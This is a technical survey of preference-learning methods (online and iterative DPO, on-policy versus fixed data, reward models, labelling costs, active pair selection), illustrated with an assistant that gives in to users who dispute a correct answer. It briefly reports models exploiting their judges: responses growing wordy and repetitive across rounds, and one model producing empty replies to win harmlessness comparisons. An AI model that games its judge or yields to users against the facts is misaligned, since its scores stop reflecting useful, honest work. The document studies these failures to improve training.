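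More rounds may not fix this. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, RLHF finds the best available policy and online DPO may not, even with a carefully designed sampler. If the reward model is the limited one instead, online DPO has the advantage. The paper also constructs a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ labels, DPO's error on this task is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features achieves about $k\ln d/n$. If 5 of 1,000 features are relevant, DPO needs roughly 29 times as many labels for the same error, ignoring constants. A narrow flaw may well have this structure, in which case a separate reward model would learn the correction from fewer judgments.

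An exact judge is perhaps the least realistic assumption. Kim and colleagues note that with any other judge the model converges to that judge's preferences, so good coverage only speeds up convergence to the wrong target. They also analyze training directly on a reward model's score differences. This removes the randomness of individual choices and speeds up convergence, but the reward model's error remains however many samples the developer adds. When the flaw is rare, the judge's other preferences matter too. In the batch with 20 useful contrasts, the other 9,980 pairs compare replies that are almost all sound, so their labels reflect other preferences, such as for length or a friendly tone. Most of the training signal then concerns something other than the flaw, which can easily cause side effects.

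Finally, the prompts in Kim and colleagues' analysis come from one fixed distribution, and the guarantee is an average over it. Targeted recollection deliberately changes that distribution. The theorem can then apply to conversations in which users object to correct answers, but not to poems or SQL queries. The designed sampler comes closest to what developers do because it chooses prompts as well as responses, but it draws half of every batch from the current model on ordinary prompts, and its guarantee depends on that half.

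## Experiments comparing the model's own outputs with fixed preference data

In theory, on-policy pairs should work better than fixed preference data once the model sometimes writes a good reply, but there is little theoretical reason to expect much from them before that. Experimental results have largely matched this, though some experiments changed the judge as well as the source of the responses. A fair comparison needs the same prompts, judge and number of labels for both kinds of data.

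### The 2024 results and their judges

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 with online DPO, using the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. They also trained the same model offline, using ordinary DPO on existing human labels. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they preferred the online model in 60% of comparisons and the offline model in 4%. The offline model's win rate on summaries fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while the online model's kept rising.

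The online model also had a different judge, and the choice of judge greatly affected the results. On summaries, Google's Gemini Pro preferred the online model to the offline one 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L had labeled the online model's pairs, 47% with a smaller judge, and 36% with a judge of the model's own size. In that last case, human raters gave the online and offline models similar scores, 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Fresh samples with a weak judge were therefore no better than old samples with human labels, and the headline result reflects the combination of fresh samples and a strong judge.

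Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, avoided this problem. They trained a reward model on the fixed pairs and used it to label the fresh responses, so on-policy training received no new preference judgments. In one test, the goal was the shortest possible reply, which the starting model rarely wrote, and on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result. In another, the gowas the average reply length in the dataset, and all methods did about equally well. They conclude that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model.

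Length is unusually easy to correct, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the theoretical warning about replies the model never writes. One of two samples is nearly always shorter, and a model trained to prefer it will write slightly shorter replies in the next batch. An assistant that always switches from Canberra to Sydney can't improve gradually in this way, because each reply either keeps the right answer or abandons it. The result therefore probably applies better to flaws that vary by degree, such as wordiness or flattery.

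Fixed datasets also vary in label quality. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its scores matched the chosen-rejected order in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of that disagreement must be the reward model's error. But by filtering the five datasets on several quality signals, they built a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and beat it on key benchmarks, without sampling from the model being trained. A fixed dataset can thus do worse in a comparison because of bad labels, even if its responses are useful.

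### When the model's own replies are too weak

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, used the same prompts and the same judge for off-policy and on-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from many language models. They relabeled these pairs with PairRM, a small reward model that compares two responses directly. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt and PairRM chose the preferred one.

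They trained each model for two iterations and tried every order of the two sources, with the latest model as the reference each time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, whereas Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
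| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first iteration, Llama gained three times as much from on-policy pairs, built from the model's own outputs, as from off-policy pairs, taken from fixed preference data. Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy pairs as from off-policy ones, and two on-policy iterations left it below the level it reached after one off-policy iteration. When on-policy pairs followed that off-policy iteration, they added 12.5 points, bringing Zephyr to 33.3%. Using the two sources in the reverse order gave 22.2%.

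Phi-2 barely learned from either source. Most of its changes in win rate are too small to interpret, because a rate near 5% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has not yet learned what the judge rewards and seldom writes a good response, so it benefits more from varied pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write decent responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after training on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never left the injection stage.

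To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they built another dataset for Zephyr in which Llama wrote both responses in every pair. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses in each pair were similar, as they are in on-policy pairs. The responses were also good, with GPT-4 preferring them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time after adjusting for length. Training the SFT version of Zephyr on Llama's pairs raised its score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for training on UltraFeedback. When Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs raised its score by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for training on UltraFeedback again.

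This supports the two stages, with some reservations. The paper describes only one off-policy dataset, so the 3.0-point gain apparently comes from a second pass over pairs that Zephyr had already seen. The gain from such a pass would be small under almost any theory. "Diversity" here means the gap between the probabilities that a model assigns to the two responses in a pair, which is closer to contrast than to variety across the dataset. In the second iteration, Zephyr's own samples beat Llama's only after the adjustment for length, 33.3% to 29.3%. Their raw win rates were both about 37%.

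### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing which source to use before training. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two responses from the model with each of two from the fixed dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer trains on on-policy pairs, and otherwise on the fixed ones. The researchers ran the test on 2,000 prompts, which makes 8,000 comparisons, and estimate that it takes 3.2% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

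The reasoning behind the test starts from an ideal distribution of responses, $\pi_G$, defined so that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log\pi_G$ as the reward. A source approximates $\pi_G$ well if it ranks responses the way the judge does. Each source usually assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's, so its ranking agrees with the judge's exactly when the judge prefers its responses. Counting how often the judge prefers each source's responses is therefore enough to tell which source approximates $\pi_G$ better.

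Before any preference training, the model's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after its off-policy iteration. Sun and colleagues added two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and across all five the test correctly identified the better source for DPO in 14 of 15 cases. This result is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because nine of the cases involve models with win rates below 10%, where the two sources mostly differed by less than two points.

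The one wrong prediction was for Zephyr after an on-policy iteration. Its own responses won 58% of the comparisons, but off-policy pairs then added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs only 5.5. With SLiC-HF, another loss for training on pairs, following the test would have made Llama much worse in one case. After Llama had trained on off-policy pairs, its own responses won 66% of comparisons, yet training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

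The test also fits the two-stage account less well than the paper implies. It measures only whose responses the judge rates higher. By that standard, Llama's responses should have made a better first dataset for Zephyr than UltraFeedback, but they produced less than half the gain. Developers who use the test should also check that the two responses within each pair differ in the way that matters.

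Zephyr's results suggest starting with off-policy pairs that contain the wanted behavior when the model cannot yet produce it. Once the assistant sometimes keeps Canberra as its answer, its own samples become worth labeling. This matches Kim and colleagues' theorem that later rounds can help only if the first batch is large enough.

The test should use prompts that trigger the flaw. A model may win 62% of comparisons on general prompts but lose nearly every comparison in conversations where a user objects to a correct answer. Sun and colleagues used only general prompts, so how well the test works for a narrow flaw is unknown.

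### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the chosen and rejected responses separately. The experiments start from the SFT version of Tülu-3 8B and use five responses per prompt, which a large reward model ranks from best to worst. When the best response was always chosen, the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback prompts stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, regardless of which response was rejected. When the worst response was always rejected, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved.

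Some of the benefit that developers often attribute to a wide quality gap in a preference pair comes from the chosen response, which is usually better when the gap is wide. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while higher-quality chosen responses at a similar gap added 7 to 9 points.

The paper also examines a design that suits corrections well: the chosen response comes from a person or a stronger model, and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the model in training. It proves that, for small $\beta$, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The reason is that DPO lowers the probability of each rejected response, but if those responses are random samples from the model, the pushes cancel on average:

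$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The sum is always one, so its gradient is zero, leaving only the push toward the chosen response and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning. On a smaller dataset, the two scored 19.0% and 18.7%.

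A developer can avoid this cancellation by keeping only the samples that show the flaw. Averaged over those samples, the same gradient equals $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{flaw}\mid x)$, where $P_\theta(\text{flaw}\mid x)$ is the total probability of a flawed response to that prompt. Lowering the probability of those samples therefore directly makes the flaw less likely. If the assistant keeps Canberra half the time, pairing an ideal reply with any reply it writes wastes half the rejected responses on replies that were already right. The paper does not test keeping only flawed samples.

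Its result also seems to conflict with that of Tajwar and colleagues, who found that DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone when the goal was the shortest reply. The chosen responses in that experiment were far from the goal, so imitating them could improve the model only so much, and learning what to avoid improved it further. A developer with excellent replies to imitate needs the rejected responses less than one who can only rank the model's own attempts.

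A further experiment mixed on-policy rejected responses into the fixed data, as 10% or 20% of the total. A 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the fixed data had good chosen responses, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when it had poor ones. A 20% share brought no further gain in either case. The mixture improved math slightly, but with the good data it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 58.6 to 56.7. The paper avoids larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data makes training unstable. This does not always happen, since Llama gained 20 points from on-policy pairs alone in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

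### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers seem to disagree about Zephyr. If the chosen response mattered most, Llama's pairs should have helped the SFT model more than UltraFeedback's did. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* itself contains a formula that suggests why they helped less. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the two are drawn independently, the policy with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

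$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When one model writes both responses, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ can be nearly the same. The ratio is then close to one, and the model learns little from the pair, however good the responses are. The paper's experiments don't reach this extreme, because even its narrow-gap datasets kept a clear difference in quality. Its finding that the chosen response matters most is therefore best limited to pairs in which the rejected response is recognizably different.

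This removes most of the conflict. Both papers also found that on-policy data works better once the model has good examples to build on, whether from an earlier iteration or from the rest of the mixture. But the formula does not explain why Llama's pairs helped Zephyr more in the second iteration than in the first, even though the contrast within those pairs had not changed. The two-stage account explains that result, but the evidence for this account comes from a single model.

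For the Canberra flaw, the chosen reply should be one the developer would be happy for the assistant to repeat, and the rejected reply should differ by giving in. Two polite replies that both keep Canberra as the answer make a poor pair, even if a judge can rank them.

### Flaws that grow over repeated rounds

Each new round can also reinforce the judge's minor preferences in the model, most clearly a preference for longer responses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, with a larger reward model as the judge. After one pass over the first round's pairs, further passes brought no significant improvement, while new rounds raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.4% to 57.6%. By then the model's responses were on average nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and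 contained meaningless repetition. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 45.5%.

The decline also appeared on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, the model scored 18.1% after three rounds, compared with 22.1% after ordinary DPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, it ended slightly below the model it started from. Even a slight preference for longer responses can compound, because each round samples from a model that the previous round made wordier and then favors the longer responses again.

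Liu and colleagues countered this by adding 0.02 times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses to the margin inside the DPO loss. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the pair starts the round with a training weight of 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5; if it is 100 tokens shorter, the pair starts at 0.88. Average length then barely changed from the first round to the third, and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%.

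Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, which had no length penalty. It then fell to 66.4% in the second round and 65.8% in the third, both of which had the penalty. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K score for three rounds without the penalty, so either the penalty or the extra rounds could have caused the drop. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, gives some further reason to suspect the penalty. Its length-regularized version of DPO shortened responses but did worse than plain DPO, especially on math and code, where a hard problem may need a long answer.

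Sun and colleagues also saw responses get longer. Zephyr's more than tripled in length over its best two iterations, and Llama's grew by 29% over two on-policy iterations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), by contrast, sentence length collapsed over repeated cycles of DPO. A fixed length penalty would presumably make that collapse worse, so developers need to check how length is changing before they choose a remedy.

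That paper mainly examines whether a model's traits grow stronger when it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two traits labeled "lucky" and "bliss" in the paper tended to strengthen when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, and some runs ended at an extreme. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. This favors restarting from an earlier checkpoint in correction rounds, at least when the developer worries about side effects building up.

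More rounds can also reverse earlier gains. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that plain iterative DPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference avoided the drop and reached 31.6%, while an average with learned weights reached 38.8%. These results suggest that a reference model that changes with each round contributes to the drop, in line with Kim and colleagues' warning.

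*DIVE* (2025) argues that preference training also makes a model's responses more alike and that this effect accumulates over rounds. Similar responses make weak pairs, for the same reason that two responses from Llama taught the SFT version of Zephyr little. To counter this, the paper proposes drawing more responses per question and selecting pairs from all earlier rounds instead of only the latest. Older responses are less on-policy, but they may be the only ones that still show the flaw clearly.

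### Average win rates and named flaws

Nearly all of these results are averages over general prompts, but a correction targets a particular behavior that may be rare or absent on those prompts. If a flaw appears in 1% of benchmark responses and always makes the model lose the comparison, removing it completely raises the win rate by at most one point, and by less if some of the repaired responses still lose. That is small next to the gap of more than six points between on-policy and off-policy pairs for Llama in the first iteration. AlpacaEval also consists of single requests, so it doesn't test how the model responds when a user says that a correct answer, such as Canberra, is wrong. Llama's win rate could have risen from 24.6% to 44.5% whether the model gave in less often than before, just as often, or more often because PairRM favored agreeable replies.

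The experiment closest to a targeted correction changed the length of responses. Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to favor responses that were helpful and very short, and the average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. But human raters' scores for quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the 3.19 of the model before preference training, so the shorter responses lost nearly all the quality that training had added. Guo and colleagues also estimate that a visible change in behavior took about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples, which is practical with a language model as judge but far too many for a small team of people.

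## Experiments on what new labels cost and how far they stretch

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labeled TikTok comments as hateful or not for about 8.3 cents each, and GPT-5.2 labeled the same pool of comments for a tenth of a cent each. At those prices, one judgment for each of the 256,000 samples in Guo and colleagues' estimate would cost about $21,000 from crowdworkers or less than $300 from GPT-5.2. Preference pairs would probably cost more to label, because the judge has to read a prompt and two whole replies instead of one short comment.

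Human labels cost more when the task is harder. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators worked out whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example, but each usable example cost 93 cents because the researchers had to pay every worker and kept only some workers' answers. For actual preference comparisons, Singhal and colleagues spent $60 on 500 labels from GPT-4 in 2024.

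| What the judge labeled | Judge | Price per label |
|---|---|---|
| One TikTok comment (2026) | Crowdworkers | $0.083 |
| One TikTok comment (2026) | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| One pronoun example (2026) | Crowdworkers | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable |
| One pronoun example (2026) | Local students | $0.69 |
| One pair of chat replies (2024) | GPT-4 | $0.12 |

The people in the pronoun study also took one to two hours to label 100 examples. At that speed, 10,000 labels take 100 to 200 hours of work, which matters when each correction round has to wait for them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns that the API price of a machine label may not reflect the resources used to run the model.

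### The other costs of a round

Judging is one cost among five. The developer also has to find prompts, sample responses, retrain the model and test it again.

The choice of prompts greatly affects the price of a useful label. If a random batch of 10,000 pairs contains only 20 that contrast a flawed reply with a sound one, as in the earlier arithmetic for a rare flaw, human labels at 8.3 cents each cost $41.50 per useful pair. Targeted prompts that yield 950 such pairs in a batch of the same size reduce this to 87 cents, a larger saving than any plausible discount from a human judge.

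Sampling can take longer than training. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds on 8,000 math problems with four GPUs. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, and judging took almost no compute because a rule checked the final answers. The whole process took about a day, or three days on a single GPU. A comparable reinforcement-learning run that they cite used 32 newer GPUs for a day and a half.

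The cost of testing is the hardest to estimate, because one trained model may not be representative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* repeated its runs with three random seeds and found settings where average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 16. That is roughly the result expected if one model degraded badly and the other two were unharmed. A developer who trains only one model could get either kind, so a reliable test of a recipe may require training several.

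### Two uses for the same labels

Labels are expensive, so it matters which models the developer trains on them. Singhal and colleagues compared training only the policy on new labels with their method, D2PO, which also trains a separate reward model on them. The reward model then labels many more pairs for the policy.

D2PO starts with a policy and a reward model trained on the same 1,600 pairs, and repeats these steps:

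1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model picks the better response, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO.
3. At intervals, a trusted judge labels a small selection of the recent pairs.
4. Both models train on the trusted labels.

The policy therefore learns mostly from cheap labels, while the reward model learns only from trusted ones. In four artificial tasks the trusted judge was a formula, so the researchers could measure success exactly:

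| Task | New trusted labels | Reward model's labels | D2PO against training the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns in a short text | 1,000 | 16,000 | Reached the top reward sooner |
| Use as many of 30 given words as possible | 4,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
| Write text that is likely under a large model and unlikely under a small one | 2,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
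| Work out an arithmetic expression step by step | 2,000 | 32,000 | No clear advantage |

How many labels this saves is less certain. Singhal and colleagues write that on the 30-word task D2PO reached a reward of about 35 with 100 new labels, while training the policy alone took 300. The maximum reward on that task is 30, so these figures probably come from the noun task, where rewards go higher.

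Training the policy more often on each trusted label doesn't give the same benefit as using a reward model. On the 30-word task, with 4,000 labels, one update per batch gave a reward of 12.1, four gave 16.2, and sixteen gave 2.1. D2PO makes as many updates as the sixteen-update run, but its reward model supplies new pairs to train on, which is why it helps.

Labels on the starting model's responses were even less useful. With 50,000 of them, ordinary DPO reached 6.9 on the same task. Training a reward model once on those labels and using it to judge fresh responses got the policy to 7.8. Both scores are less than half of what 4,000 labels on fresh responses achieved without any reward model. As the policy changed, the fixed reward model became less accurate on the policy's responses, at times falling to about 50%, which is chance. The regularly updated reward model in D2PO stayed above chance.

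The artificial tasks used language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Singhal and colleagues also tried D2PO on general chat with a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 labels from GPT-4. It earned higher rewards from the judge than the alternatives, but the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 showed no consistent pattern. The evidence is modest for a method that adds a second model to the training loop.

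### Whether the scorer has to be separate

The policy contains an implicit reward, so Singhal and colleagues tried using it in place of the reward model. This version failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the 30-word task, though it did best on the task with the large and small models. They suspect that training the policy on its own noisy labels made its implicit reward less accurate. A separate copy trained with DPO only on trusted labels did about as well as the reward model. Keeping the scorer's own labels out of its training thus seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss.

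Later work attributes more of the benefit to the reward model itself. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model was more accurate at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses in every case. When they flipped preference labels at random, the DPO model could memorize the labels completely, while the reward model stayed at chance. Memorizing noise is a bad sign in a model used to judge responses. The reward model has much less room to do this because it reduces a whole response to one number, whereas DPO's implicit reward adds up a term for every token.

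This helps explain why iterative DPO can beat ordinary DPO even when a reward model trained on the fixed pairs supplies all the new labels, as in Tajwar and colleagues' tests. After one round of this, a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached an average win rate of only 41.2%, but after three rounds it reached 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for DPO on the original pairs. Zhang and colleagues accept that fresh samples account for some of the improvement, and attribute another part to the reward model learning more from the same labels.

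Tu and colleagues updated a scorer together with the policy on math problems, as D2PO does. Their scorer graded each step of a solution, and retraining it took 7,500 queries to the language model DeepSeek-V3 per round. Over three rounds, the policy's average score rose from 62.7% to 65.8%, and the scorer got better at finding wrong steps. They did not train the policy directly on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, so we can't tell whether training the scorer was the best use of them. In a single round, pairs chosen by the scorer did no better than pairs chosen by checking the final answer (62.8% and 63.0%). The policy's score rose to 64.0% when they chose rejected responses from the wrong solutions that the scorer had rated highly.

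### Imitating several rounds with old pairs

If much of the benefit comes from the reward model, a developer might get some of it without sampling anything. Zhang and colleagues propose a method of this kind called DP3O. It first trains a reward model on the existing pairs, then has it estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each pair is really better. The policy trains toward the target

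$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

instead of toward 1, as in ordinary DPO. The setting $\alpha$ controls how far the developer trusts the original label over the reward model.

Suppose an annotator chose the firm Canberra reply over a similar one that also kept Canberra, and the reward model gives that choice a probability of 0.6. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two replies' implicit rewards for as long as training continues. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target probability is 0.8, so training widens the gap only until it reaches $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, and narrows it if it is larger. This target gap is smaller when the reward model gives the annotator's choice a lower probability, so doubtful labels move the model less.

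| Method | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. With clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, and it took 42% less training time than iterative DPO.

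The results with flipped labels are more useful for someone planning a correction. When almost half the labels were wrong, iterative DPO produced a model that won only 17% of comparisons against the model it started from. The reward model had learned little of value, and each round turned its guesses into thousands of confident labels. Because a reward model extends bad labels to new pairs as effectively as good ones, a developer should probably have a second judge check a few hundred of the original labels before using one.

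Because DP3O adds no new responses, it is useful only when the old pairs already cover the flawed behavior.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses costs little, so another way to save on labels is active selection, which means generating many pairs and sending only the most informative to the judge. Singhal and colleagues tried this within D2PO by picking the pairs whose two responses had the closest reward model scores, and found that random pairs generally worked about as well.

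*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the idea more thoroughly in online DPO, comparing an active method with a random one that had the same number of labels. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. From the response pairs for those prompts, it then picks the ones whose implicit rewards differ most, which is the opposite of D2PO's rule. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

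Active selection had a higher average win rate than random pairs in 10 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and random pairs had the higher rate in the other 17. Random pairs also did better in all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 model as judge. When the judge was GPT-5 itself, the win rate over the starting model was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected ones.

Active selection was also slow, because the model has to generate and score many candidates that it then discards. One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, which is the price of roughly 140 machine labels at the GPT-5.2 rate above but of fewer than two human labels. With human judges, even a slight saving in labels would therefore pay for the computing, but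 the experiments found no consistent saving.

### Win rates that hide a ruined model

In the same experiments, win rates sometimes rose while the model lost general ability. With the weak reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs won 98% of harmlessness comparisons against its starting version, but its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points.

In the most extreme example, Gemma-2B ended up producing empty responses. Its sampled responses averaged 206 characters before training and 59 after 200 steps, and by step 500 all 16 were empty. Empty responses are harmless, and the model's win rate was above 70% according to the judge, a reward model built for safety. Llama-3.2-3B, trained against the weak judge, responded with a remark about a rigged election when asked what naphthalene does.

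Active selection protected Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and the safety judge, and by 12.4 with random pairs and the weak judge, but barely changed with active pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active selection may help reduce variation between runs in fragile models. But the protection was unreliable on general instructions, where Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both active and random pairs when using Skywork, a strong open reward model. With the weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on general instructions with active pairs but gained 1.1 with random ones.

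A better judge made more difference. In all six comparisons with GPT-5 models, neither method lowered average benchmark accuracy by more than 0.1 points. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has reason to pay for better judging and ordinary benchmark tests before clever selection.

### The case for choosing pairs

Two papers from later in 2026 reach more favorable conclusions. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study a developer who generates all the candidate responses from the starting model and must choose the pairs before seeing any labels. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of the DPO policy from the best policy is proportional, up to constants, to

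$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the model's weights could change, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse. The matrix $I$ describes how much each direction affects what the model writes. The expression is large when the pairs reveal little about a direction that matters.

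Suppose two directions matter equally, one for friendliness of tone and one for standing by a correct answer, and every pair tests exactly one of them. If 99% of pairs test tone, the trace is $1/0.99+1/0.01$, or about 101. If half the pairs test each direction, the trace is 4, so the balanced set needs about one twenty-fifth as many labels to reach the same shortfall. The best choice of pairs depends on the policy the developer is trying to reach, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues prove that using the starting model in place of that policy works nearly as well if the two are close.

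Their tests on language models are less decisive than the theory. GPT-2-large achieved a better balance of reward and distance from the reference model when trained on 175 selected pairs of film-review continuations than when trained on the first 175 prompts or on two arbitrary responses per prompt. Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge, did better with 80,400 or 96,480 pairs selected from a pool of 160,800 than with arbitrary pairs. The model did not write new responses after training began in any of these experiments.

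Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, do collect pairs over several rounds. Their method decides both which pair to label and which question to ask about it. A judge might rate a pair for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both, and each answer uses up one label. For each objective, a small model predicts the probability $p$ that the judge will prefer the first response. The policy's implicit reward gives its own probability $q$. The method prefers labels for which

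$$|q-p|\times\text{novelty}$$

is large, where novelty measures how much the resulting update would differ from those that earlier labels for that objective produced.

This score differs from uncertainty. If the policy and the predictor both give 0.5, the judge's answer is as uncertain as it can be, but the score is zero. If old training has left the policy with an implicit probability of 0.12 for the firm Canberra reply, and the predictor gives a 0.9 probability that the judge will prefer it, the score is 0.78 and the pair ranks near the top of the list. Selecting unpredictable prompts could miss this flaw, because a model that always switches to Sydney is very predictable. The new score can still find it if some candidate reply keeps Canberra and the predictor has learned to rate that reply highly.

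All methods received 300 labels in each of six rounds, 1,800 in total, with reward models acting as judges. The new method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage over random selection was clearest when there were only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Model | Random | Two older active methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 and 8.61 | 10.72 |
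| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 and 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 and 8.98 | 9.66 |

With four or five objectives, the improvement over random selection was at most 0.65 on scores between 67 and 81. The older active methods, which do not choose between objectives, scored below random selection in every row of the table. That agrees with *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

### Why the conclusions differ

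The studies disagree partly because they compare selected pairs with different alternatives. Fresh samples from the current model are already concentrated on responses it is likely to give, so a random pair is often informative. Han and colleagues choose from a pool written before training, where a random or arbitrary pair may be much less useful. The studies also differ in how many labels they use, and a few wasted labels matter more among 175 than among thousands.

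The selection rules also differ. Unpredictable responses and large reward gaps are indirect signs that a label will help, while the newer methods try to estimate the change the label would cause. Vu and colleagues can also skip questions whose answers they expect to agree with the policy, which further reduces labeling.

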